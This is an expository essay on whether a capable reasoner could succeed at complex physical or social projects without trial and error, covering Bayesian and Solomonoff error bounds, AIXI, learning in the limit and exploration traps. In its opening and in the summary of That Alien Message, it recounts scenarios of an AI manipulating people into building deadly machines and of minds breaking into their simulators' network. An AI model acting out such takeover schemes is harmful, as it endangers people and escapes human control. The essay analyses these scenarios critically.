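# Can a sufficiently capable reasoner solve complex physical and social systems on the first try?

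## What the claim says and the argument against it

People usually get a complex thing to work by trying it, watching it fail and trying again. Some writers see this as a weakness of human reasoners. They hold that a capable enough reasoner could study what people already know, think it through, and get a new machine, medicine or policy right on the first try. Others hold that the world is too complex for any reasoner to do that. A reasoner here is any person, group or machine that draws conclusions from evidence and acts on them. A first try is the first full attempt at the thing itself, so tests of its parts do not count. The reasoner may use data that others gathered earlier.

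Philosophers and physicists have long discussed this question, but much recent writing on it concerns artificial intelligence, because forecasts of what a very capable AI could do depend on how much trial and error it would need. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described an AI that orders custom proteins by email, persuades someone to mix them, and obtains a microscopic factory for building deadly machines. Nikita Sokolsky replied in *Contra EY* (2022) that the story assumes, without saying so, that the AI could complete the whole design without the many failures that human inventors go through.

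### Readings of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Suppose a town wants a bridge where nobody has built one. It will build the bridge once, using steel and concrete that laboratories have already tested to breaking point. Can the engineer get it right on the first try?

If "right" means never erring about anything, the answer is no. The engineer would have to know which bolt will rust first and how far the deck will sag at noon on a given day ten years from now. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that no device inside the universe can meet this standard. For every device that predicts, observes or remembers, there is some yes-or-no question that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. His construction for a computer in a deterministic, classical universe is short:

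- Take all the states of the universe in which the computer's screen shows "yes" at a certain moment.
- Let the laws of physics carry those states forward to a later moment, and call the resulting set H.
- Ask the computer whether the universe will lie outside H at that later moment.

If the screen shows "yes", the universe is in one of the states that lead into H, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the universe is in some other state and ends up outside H, so the answer is also wrong. Neither more computing power nor typing the correct answer into the program beforehand helps. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states the same kind of limit for both predicting and controlling a system.

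The proof rules out a reasoner that is certain never to err, but not one that rarely errs. Wolpert notes that the limits often do not matter in practice, because the troublesome question may not be one that people care about. The town cares only that the bridge carries its traffic. An engineer with good data on the materials and the riverbed can usually deliver that without building a trial bridge first, despite making mistakes about individual bolts.

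Predicting a system also differs from steering it, which means bringing it into a desired state. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that a spectator who cannot guess any of the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves can still expect him to win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point with the chess program Stockfish. Both examples concern a spectator, but the person steering can also succeed without predicting every detail. A bridge engineer can choose a deck stiff enough to withstand ordinary gusts without forecasting each one. In the discussion under *Contra EY*, one commenter argues that if the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5 per cent with its surroundings, a designer can supply 10 per cent more than the usual amount and skip the exact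 calculation. Steering is sometimes harder than predicting, however. For example, astronomers can predict eclipses very precisely but cannot move them.

The last ambiguity is how much data the reasoner starts with. An engineer who had never seen steel under load could not deduce its breaking strength by reasoning alone, so her first bridge would be a gamble. The engineer in the example has the results of tests that other people ran over generations. Another commenter on Sokolsky's essay imagines a highly capable AI that appears in 1760 with little knowledge. It would need many experiments and perhaps eighty years to establish itself, though the commenter attributes more of that delay to the lack of computers. The same AI today could start from atomic theory and a library of published measurements. Someone who claims that a reasoner could succeed "without trial and error" nearly always means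 without further trial and error, so what has to be shown is that the reasoner could succeed using the results of past trials.

### The argument from complexity

The case against first-try success can be set out in four premises.

1. The world holds more structure than a reasoner inside it can represent.
2. The reasoner must therefore simplify.
3. A simplified model fails somewhere.
4. The reasoner cannot always know in advance where.

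Those who accept the premises conclude that every reasoner will err, and so must experiment and try again.

Sokolsky argues that the physical universe would limit even a creature with an IQ of 500, which could not become omniscient through intellect alone. As evidence, he cites past inventions that took decades. He rejects the reply that an AI could simulate physics and perfect its inventions inside the simulation, because he thinks it is unreasonable to assume that a computer can simulate the relevant systems perfectly, or that it can do so efficiently.

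Other writers base the argument on the difficulty of problems rather than the size of the world. However capable a reasoner becomes, there is always a harder problem, and a reasoner whose ambitions grow with its abilities will keep meeting problems it cannot yet solve. Practical knowledge comes mostly from people who tried something and wrote down what happened, so there is no record to consult for a radically new undertaking. No increase in ability refutes this version, but its weakness is that a reasoner with a fixed goal, such as building the town's bridge, need not take on harder problems.

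The argument's best-supported premise is that the world exceeds the reasoner's capacity to model it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. A complete model would have to include Emmy herself in full detail. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea mathematical by treating the agent as a small machine running inside a world that is itself a computation. One example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. Such a world can contain an agent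 of any finite size and always has more capacity than the agent. The paper also shows that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. That result depends on a measure of success that rewards continual adaptation, so it is a weaker objection when the goal is to do a single thing once.

But the premise compares the reasoner with the whole world, and most goals involve only part of it. A more careful version is the big world hypothesis from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. The hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which quotes it from Javed and Sutton (2024), also describes a rival view that a good enough simulator would capture the process that generates reality, so an agent trained in it could act in the real world without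 practice there. The hypothesis itself leaves room for exceptions, since it covers "many" problems rather than all.

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) locates the boundary between the two situations by modelling a decision-maker who faces a series of ever larger problems. If the decision-maker's memory grows faster than the problems' complexity, the loss due to limited memory shrinks towards zero. If it doesn't, the loss persists, and under a further assumption performance eventually gets worse even though total memory keeps growing, because the memory available for each state of the world does not grow. Whether a reasoner lives in a big world therefore depends on the problem.

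An agent too small to represent its whole world does not necessarily need a simplified theory of it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a small agent might know the true laws and exact starting conditions of its world, since these could be compact, and still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. Such an agent has an exact theory but simplifies when it calculates.

A simplified model is almost certainly wrong about something, but the plan may not depend on that part. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on why even a superintelligence could not answer every question, gives the example of a subway map, which works very well for getting from Brooklyn to Queens but is useless for finding the hills. A model keeps the answers to some questions by discarding the answers to others, so simplification does no harm if the plan needs only the answers the model keeps. *Smaller Abstract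 State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a technical counterpart, showing that a small, finite set of abstract states can support near-optimal decisions in environments too large to model exactly.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, because a reasoner who knew exactly where its model broke down could plan around those places. *The Structure of Opacity* supports the premise with results from the theory of computation. For instance, no general procedure finds the shortest description of a given string of symbols, so no general procedure can tell whether a process has a simpler description that hasn't been found. The essay acknowledges that these are worst-case theorems, which leave open the possibility that every problem anyone cares about is one of the easy ones. It doubts this because searches for shortcuts have repeatedly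 failed. There is good evidence that a reasoner cannot *always* know where its model fails, but the theorems do not prove the much stronger claim that it usually cannot know.

Commenters on *Contra EY* argue that an AI with one goal need not solve every problem, because it can recognise and avoid most of the hard cases and choose designs that are easy to simulate. Another commenter doubts that easy designs will always suffice, because chemists still run experiments to learn the outcome of fairly simple reactions, and nobody can build a machine from parts whose behaviour they do not understand. The commenters do not reach agreement, and could not, since whether an easy design suffices depends on the machine.

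Even if all four premises are true, they show only that every reasoner is wrong about something, not that a given plan will fail on the first try. To show that, the argument must also establish that the plan relies on something the reasoner's model gets wrong, and that the error is large enough to make the plan fail. This is usually false for a conventional bridge. Nobody has shown that it is false for a microscopic factory unlike anything in existence, and the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the first one would work.

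### The ideal reasoner

Defenders of the claim reply more radically that such errors reveal the shortcomings of particular reasoners, and that an ideal reasoner, with unlimited computing power and the ability to weigh every hypothesis correctly by the evidence, would not make them. This reply denies the first premise, that the world holds more than the reasoner can represent. Without that limit, the reasoner would not need to simplify.

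What correct weighing involves is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose an inspector knows that exactly one of a bridge's eight cables has a hidden flaw and has no reason to suspect one more than another. She has eight hypotheses. The probability she gives each one before seeing the evidence is its prior, here 1/8. She then scans four of the cables together with an instrument that never errs, and it reports a flaw. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

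P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

If any one of the scanned cables has the flaw, this report is certain. Each cable had a prior probability of 1/8 and the report had an overall probability of 1/2, so the new probability for each scanned cable is 1 × 1/8 ÷ 1/2, or 1/4. The other four cables drop to zero. Evidence that halves a set of equally likely hypotheses provides one bit, so two more such scans, three bits in all, would identify the cable. If the instrument were right only three times in four, the same report would raise each scanned cable only to 3/16 and lower each of the others to 1/16, so the scan would provide less than one bit.

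The prior also limits how badly such a reasoner can do. One can score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, in the same online supplement, explains that developers use this score to train AI systems to predict. Demski and Garrabrant note that a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule can never fall behind any hypothesis on her list by more than a fixed total on this score, set by that hypothesis's prior probability. For a prior of 1/8, the total is three bits.

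Bayesian updating cannot identify the true hypothesis if it is not on the reasoner's list, and it is never on the list of a reasoner too small to hold a true model of its world. If the flaw is in a tower and the inspector considered only cables, she gave the truth a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Her predictions will still do about as well as those of the best hypothesis she has. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that her probabilities may oscillate forever, that her confidence may stop matching her accuracy, and that she may misidentify causes, which is a serious problem for anyone who means to act.

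An ideal reasoner avoids this problem by considering every computable world. The best-known formal example is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter. It takes its prior from Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant write that the theory defines rationality by constructing an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. The objection therefore defeats the first premise only for a reasoner outside the world, which no actual person or machine can be.

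The reply is partly right. Better reasoners make fewer mistakes from weighing evidence badly or calculating hastily, and there may be many such mistakes to remove. But better reasoning can't supply missing evidence. For example, an inspector of unlimited intellect who has the result of only one scan still has four cables to choose from.

### Questions to ask of a particular case

*The Structure of Opacity* suggests responding to any large claim about prediction by asking what is being predicted, at what scale, from what information, and by what standard of success. For a claim about a first try, it is best to ask the questions in this order.

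1. What is the goal, and what would count as reaching it? A claim of infallibility fails here.
2. What data does the reasoner have at the start, and which parts may it test beforehand?
3. Do those data single out the answer that the plan needs, or do several rival answers fit them equally well?
4. Does the system stay predictable for as long as the plan has to run?
5. If the laws are known, can the reasoner compute their consequences in time?
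6. Will people change their behaviour when they learn of the plan or feel its effects?
7. Where one of these answers leaves a gap, which experiments would close it, and how many would it take?
8. How have first attempts at similar things turned out?
9. Can the plan absorb the errors that remain, or would one of them be beyond repair?

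## How many errors an ideal reasoner still makes

A reasoner that weighs every hypothesis correctly must still learn which one is true, and it can make errors while it learns. Mathematicians have proved limits on the number of these errors. The limits are reassuring for a reasoner that only predicts, but much weaker for one that acts, as it must on a first try.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a formal ideal reasoner whose task is to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The task is broader than it sounds, because anyone can write a series of measurements as such a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the method, which comes down to four steps:

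1. Treat every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program runs on the same reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and prints its own sequence.
2. Give a program that is L binary digits long a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each digit. Every extra digit halves the weight.
3. As the data arrive, discard each program whose output disagrees with them. The surviving programs keep their weights.
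4. To predict the next digit, add up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next, and do the same for those that print 1. Each total, divided by the sum of the two, is the probability of that digit.

If M(x) stands for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the data x, the probability that the next digit is 1 is:

P(1|x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 digits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 15 digits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the reasoner gives a probability of 32/33, about 97 per cent, to the next digit being 0. If a 1 arrives instead, the shorter program no longer fits and the longer one holds all the weight.

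The method also works when outcomes are partly random. According to the treatise, a mixture of programs that each print one fixed sequence gives the same probabilities, up to a constant factor, as a mixture of all computable random processes. The reasoner can therefore learn that a coin is biased without finding a program that predicts every toss.

### Counting the errors

In a smaller case, the reasoner starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each fixes the whole sequence of digits in advance. The reasoner always predicts the digit that most of the surviving hypotheses give. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the survivors were wrong too, and they drop out. One error leaves at most 512 hypotheses, two leave at most 256, and ten leave only the true one. The reasoner therefore makes at most ten errors, however long the sequence runs.

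This argument doesn't determine when the errors happen. If the hypotheses split evenly on the first digit, the first prediction is no better than a coin toss, and further thought can't improve it because there are no data yet. Errors can also come late. If all 1,024 hypotheses agree on the first million digits and split on the next one, a million correct predictions won't help the reasoner tell which hypothesis is true.

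The same count works for Solomonoff's weights. They sum to at most 1, and each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. A true program of k digits keeps its weight of 2^−k throughout, so the reasoner can make at most k errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m digits, nothing guarantees that the reasoner makes fewer than m errors. The limit therefore gives no assurance for a plan that depends on a hundred predictions about a process that takes a thousand digits to describe.

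When the true process involves chance, even someone who knew it exactly would mispredict some digits. Solomonoff therefore measured how far the reasoner's probabilities lie from the true ones. Call the true process μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the reasoner's probability and the true probability for each possible digit, square it, and add the squares. Solomonoff proved that the expected total over all steps, for ever, satisfies:

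total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 + c

Here ln 2 is about 0.69 and c is a constant. For a process with a K of 1,000, the limit is about 693 plus c. A reasoner that gives a fair coin a 60 per cent chance of heads has a squared error of 0.02 on that toss, so it could make more than 34,000 predictions that bad before reaching the limit.

The bound holds for every computable process, including one that changes its behaviour over time. Because the total error is finite, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero. But such totals "say nothing about the nth prediction itself", as the treatise acknowledges. The reasoner also never becomes certain. After a million 1s in a row, it still gives a small probability to a 0. That probability is slightly higher than it would be after 982,093 1s, because a program that switches at a round number is shorter.

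Earlier data can greatly reduce the limit, and this is the theory's best support for the belief in first-try success. The treatise gives the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated image, which takes about a million digits to describe. At the start, the limit on total error is proportional to that million. After the reasoner has seen the image once, it only has to learn that the image repeats, which a very short program can describe. In general, the limit on future errors depends on K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program for the process given the data x already seen. A century of test results for steel lowers the limit for an engineer in the same way. But if a new project differs from everything in the record, K(μ|x) stays almost as large as K(μ), and the record lowers the limit very little.

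People usually care about only part of the data, and when the rest is complicated, a reasoner can make more errors on that part than its simplicity suggests. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider someone who wants to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple but the films are not, so an error limit based on the complexity of all the data is enormous. They prove that when a computable pattern fixes only some of the digits, the sum of the errors on those digits can grow without limit, though slowly. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, but the limit they could prove rises exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. They prove a much lower limit for sorting rules, like the one for films, that a computer can apply within a set time.

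### Reaching the truth without knowing it

A reasoner that has made its last error may have no way to know it. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner who sees examples from an unknown language (a set of strings of symbols) one at a time and guesses the language after each one. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, the guess is correct and never changes. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, a survey of work in this tradition, notes that the process never ends, because another example always arrives and the learner may always revise the guess.

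*Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an online account of the mathematics, describes a simple learner for languages with finitely many strings. It always guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings it has seen. Once every string has appeared, the guess is right and stays right, but the data don't show when this has happened. Doctors listing the side effects of a new drug face a similar problem. If the drug has finitely many side effects and each one eventually turns up, the list will one day be complete, but the doctors won't be able to tell from the list that it is.

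Gold also proved that no learner of this kind can learn every language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. A learner that succeeds on every finite language can be made to fail on the infinite one. If it sees the same few strings from the infinite language repeatedly, it eventually settles on the finite language made up of those strings. If it then sees a new string along with the old ones, again repeatedly, it eventually settles on the larger set. As this process continues, the learner sees the entire infinite language, but it changes its guess infinitely often and never settles.

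Gold's model covers only whether the learner eventually reaches the correct theory, not how quickly or with what confidence. A reasoner can have strong evidence for its theory without having proof. But anyone who plans to study a system until the theory is finished before making a first attempt needs a rule for deciding when to stop, and that rule can end the study too early.

### From predicting to acting

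In the example with 1,024 hypotheses, the reasoner sees the correct digit whatever it predicted, but a reasoner that acts often sees only the result of the action it chose. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of his ideal agent AIXI, gives an example in which one action out of a large number is correct and every other action earns nothing. A lock with ten switches works this way, because only one of its 1,024 settings opens it. Each failure rules out one setting rather than half of them, so a person could fail 1,023 times before finding the right one, while the predictor makes at most ten errors. In general, the worst-case number of errors grows in proportion to 2^K for acting but only to K for predicting. Hutter adds that information gathered beforehand can reduce the number. Someone who finds a note giving the positions of eight switches has four settings left and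 will fail at most three times.

People can keep trying to open a lock, but some situations contain a trap, an outcome from which no later action can recover. Suppose a reasoner must go through one of two unmarked doors, one of which opens onto a fatal drop. Tossing a coin gives it an even chance of survival. Unlimited computing power would not improve those odds, but evidence such as a draught under one of the doors might. In Hutter's version, one first action leads to the highest reward forever and the other leads to none forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. He concludes that no single agent can do well in both possible worlds, because the action that succeeds in one fails in the other.

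Hutter suggests that it is fairer to count such a choice as one wrong decision than to count all the reward the agent loses afterwards, since the agent had too little information to choose well. This is a reasonable way to grade a reasoner, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to let the reasoner go through the door, because that person needs to know about the loss.

The best-known proof in AIXI's favour doesn't settle the matter either. Hutter showed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that the same is true of every agent, including one that ignores everything it observes. For any agent, some computable environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes any others, so no rival can match it everywhere.

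### What exploring costs

A more demanding standard, asymptotic optimality, requires the agent to learn from its mistakes. In every computable environment, the reward it can expect from its current position must eventually approach the best that any agent could get from that position. The standard is still lenient, because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no other action available there would earn more reward.

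Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous to meet, assuming the true environment does not offer nearly perfect rewards for ever. The first step of the proof is that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tries a course of action a few times without success and gives up. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but would give perfect rewards for ever after one more try. The standard covers that environment too, so the agent can never give up on the course of action for good.

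If a course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, and the agent keeps getting the opportunity to try it, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent and keeps falling towards zero. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or reaches a state where it no longer has any real opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real world can normally destroy itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he never found out for certain.

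Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can undo every mistake. Trial and error is then safe, if slow. The theorem matters when a failure on the first try could be permanent.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, so the result does not show that every ideal reasoner destroys itself. Cohen and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it gives nothing forever. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second button never gives a reward, and it values a reward nine-tenths as much for each step of delay. Pressing the second button once at the start, then returning to the first if nothing comes, has an expected value of 0.5875, compared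 with 0.5 for staying with the first. But if the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103, and trying again has a lower expected value than returning to the first button. If the second button starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent will never find out. This caution keeps the agent out of some traps but leaves it wrong about the world.

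Cohen and colleagues offer a way to reduce the danger. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human, and learns from what the mentor does. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, who can still fall into an unfamiliar trap. The method therefore suits tasks that people already know how to do safely, such as flying an aircraft, much better than work on a kind of machine that nobody has built.

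### The choice of machine and the missing truth

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so a sequence that takes a long program on one machine may take a short one on another. Changing the machine changes the limit on prediction errors by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. That constant hardly matters over an infinite sequence, but it may matter a great deal on a first try, where a hundred extra errors at the start are a hundred failures. The treatise accepts that for any sequence, however complex, someone could design a machine that makes it look simple. It argues that only a machine built with knowledge of the sequence would have such a bias, and that a "natural" machine would not, but it offers no rigorous definition of "natural".

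For a reasoner that acts, the choice of prior can be ruinous. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" around any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that looks ordinary while the agent follows the rule but never gives another reward once the agent breaks it. While the agent follows the rule, this world produces the same observations as the ordinary ones, so the agent never sees evidence against it. AIXI with this prior will follow the rule as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. For example, if a game rewards each correctly predicted binary digit and the rule gets only every third digit right, AIXI would do worse than random guessing.

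This happens even though the agent applies Bayes' rule perfectly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate the problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers agents that use Thompson sampling. Exploration corrects a bad prior by having the agent try actions that the prior predicts will go badly, and some of those predictions may be right.

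Every limit on errors in this section also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. With the 1,024 hypotheses, an eleventh error would eliminate the last remaining one and prove that the true hypothesis was never on the list. Before that, the reasoner might have no sign that anything was wrong. The limit on a Bayesian reasoner's errors fails too, because it is proportional to ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true process. If the true process is not among the hypotheses, w is zero and the limit is infinite.

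Solomonoff induction includes every computable process, and it can also predict some uncomputable ones well. For example, a coin's bias may be a number that no program can compute, but there are computable numbers arbitrarily close to it. More generally, the treatise shows that if a computable method predicts a process well, Solomonoff induction does nearly as well, with some additional error that depends on the method's complexity. A world that contains an AIXI agent can still fall outside the processes that Solomonoff induction includes, because AIXI is itself uncomputable.

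### How closely real reasoners can approach the ideal

No computer, however powerful, can run Solomonoff induction. Its defenders reply that an unattainable ideal can still be useful. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard", and the treatise compares it with perfect play in chess. A perfect player would search every line to the end of the game, which would take far too long. The chess computer Deep Blue still beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a small part of those lines and estimating the rest.

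Chess supports only part of the case, because Deep Blue was programmed with the exact rules and had to approximate only the calculation. A reasoner that is still learning makes most of its errors because it does not yet know the rules.

Context tree weighting, originally a data compression method, is a working approximation of the induction itself. It efficiently computes the exact weighted mixture of an enormous number of rules that predict the next digit from the last few. Researchers have combined it with a search over possible actions to produce a workable approximation of AIXI, and the treatise reports promising results. The Bayesian limit on errors still applies to such a method, but only for processes that follow one of the rules it considers.

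A real reasoner, such as an engineer or an AI system, can also start with a library of knowledge about the world, which the ideal reasoner lacks because Solomonoff's prior assumes none. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents that know a good deal about Earth do better on it than AIXI would, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. The treatise shows how to give the ideal reasoner the same advantage, by measuring each program's length when the program can consult the library. An ordinary system with good records of roads and traffic could therefore make far fewer errors on its first drive than an ideal reasoner without them.

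## Whether the available data single out one answer

Existing records reduce a reasoner's errors only if they help distinguish between the possible answers to its question. Suppose someone weighs a sealed parcel that holds either one 10-kilogram casting or two 5-kilogram ones. The scale shows 10 kilograms in both cases, so weighing the parcel again wouldn't help. Shaking it might show which it holds. Similarly, some questions about causes need an intervention, which means deliberately changing something and observing the result.

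An answer is identifiable if the available kind of data could single it out from all its rivals. The number of castings is not identifiable from weight alone, however clever the person at the scale. Bayes' rule shows why, when written as odds between two hypotheses A and B:

P(A|e) / P(B|e) = P(A) / P(B) × P(e|A) / P(e|B)

If both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay where the prior put them.

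### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that people get far too little out of their data. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are a thousand times more common. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record the changes as binary digits. The changes stop after 4,194,304 digits, each worth at most one bit of evidence.

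The people of this Earth work out the message in stages:

1. Neighbouring groups of 32 digits are nearly alike, and the whole sequence nearly repeats after every 512 groups. The digits therefore form a grid, 512 groups wide and 256 rows deep.
2. Each group splits into four sets of eight, which look like four colours. But the grid changes more in one direction than in the other, and a flat picture would not.
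3. After years of study two theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in a space of five dimensions. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a system of the same kind as the Game of Life.
4. Ten years after the first grid, a second one begins. Its first 128 digits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict.
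5. The third grid shows how the movements speed up or slow down, and physicists have to revise their laws heavily. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

Later in the story, the humans discover that the senders are not very intelligent aliens whose computer is simulating the human universe. The humans get into the aliens' network, solve the alien version of protein folding by thought, and then use mail-order proteins much as the AI does in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario.

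A story can't be evidence that such inferences are possible, since its author decides what the message contains. But even in this story, a planet of geniuses studied the first grid for ten years without choosing between two theories, then settled the question with about two minutes of new starlight. Yudkowsky would answer that his characters fall far short of an ideal reasoner. He writes that nothing they do comes near the limits set by Solomonoff induction.

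He also claims that in the real world, a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. He does not claim that the machine would know the theory to be true, only that it would be directly considering it, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics.

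### What three frames contain

A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second, so the third frame comes 1/15 of a second after the first. An apple that starts to fall at the first frame has by then dropped:

½ × 9.8 m/s² × (1/15 s)² ≈ 0.022 m

For an object falling 2.2 centimetres near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of roughly GM/Rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That fraction is about 7 parts in 10 billion, so the difference over 2.2 centimetres is about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If the picture shows a metre of the scene across 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers more than 60 million times that distance.

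Even a perfect camera would hardly help. Over so short a fall, general relativity's correction to Newton's law looks almost exactly like a slight change in the strength of gravity, and the machine does not know beforehand how strong gravity should be. Newton's law with a slightly different strength would give the frames practically the same probability as general relativity, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. If the shortest program for general relativity were 20 bits longer than the one for Newton's law, Solomonoff's prior would put the odds against general relativity at about a million to one, and the three frames would barely change those odds.

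People disagree about whether Newton's law or general relativity is simpler. Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and much less work to compute. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a prior based on program length ignores computing time, and that Newton's law needs fewer symbols partly because it assumes flat space. A mind that had already explored every kind of geometry might find curved space just as natural. Nobody has settled this, but if general relativity is simpler, that advantage would come from the machine's prior, not from observing the apple.

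Yudkowsky's cautious claim may well be true, since a reasoner that lists every simple theory will have general relativity on its list. Having it there would save the reasoner time later, when data arrived that could distinguish the theories, but would not yet justify a plan that works only if general relativity is correct.

### Data fit for the purpose

The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to this passage in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He takes it to mean that the frames would make Newton's law of gravity very probable and general relativity fairly probable, though he allows that Yudkowsky may have meant less. He grants that a few frames would teach the machine a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two of them, the machine could guess that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame would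 show that things can speed up as they move. But the gains soon shrink, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20. Higher resolution doesn't help either if the camera records nothing useful, as when a 400-megapixel camera has its lens cap on.

According to titotal, the frames do not even favour Newton's law that all masses attract one another. Two apples falling side by side accelerate downwards at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 3 trillionths of a newton. With no other force acting, each would move little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay's figure is about a tenth of this, but the error does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls it. To measure such an attraction in the 1790s,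 Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

To explain the apple's fall by attraction between masses, the machine would have to suppose that a body about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view lies outside the frame. Other explanations don't require such a body. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Even if masses attract one another, the machine couldn't tell from the frames whether the force weakens with the square of the distance, with its cube, or not at all.

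At the start of the essay, titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and asks how a superintelligence could derive general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both were computer graphics made with programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Some readers had argued that apples and grass could exist only in a world with the right deeper physics, but pictures of them can exist without it. Others replied that somebody must have made the pictures, so a machine could ask which laws of nature allow for such a maker. That is a fair use of evidence, but it requires many more guesses than reasoning from the apple itself.

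One defender of Yudkowsky estimated that the laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, while a few images supply a couple of megabytes, or about 16 million bits. By that count, an ideal reasoner has about 2,000 times as much data as it needs.

The rejoinder is that the reasoner sees only pixels, so its hypothesis needs linking rules as well as physical laws. These rules must describe a camera, a planet the size of the Earth and the presence of apples on it, which makes them much longer than the laws. Because every extra digit lowers a program's prior probability equally, a program with stranger laws and simpler linking rules might be rated more probable. Neither side calculated the sizes involved, but the defender guessed that the linking rules would take about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find both the laws and the linking rules.

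The number of bits needed to pick out a hypothesis is only a minimum, because those bits also have to bear on the question. Someone could fill a gigabyte with weighings of the parcel, and most of the data in a picture of an apple describes its skin and the light falling on it. Yudkowsky accepts this limit in *That Alien Message*, where he writes that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

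A webcam records light only as three broad totals, for red, green and blue, and nobody can rebuild a full spectrum from three numbers. Its images therefore don't show in detail how a glowing object's brightness varies with wavelength, which some readers hoped to use because physicists came to quantum theory partly by studying it. A spectrograph, which spreads light out by wavelength, would record this information.

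### Neptune and Vulcan

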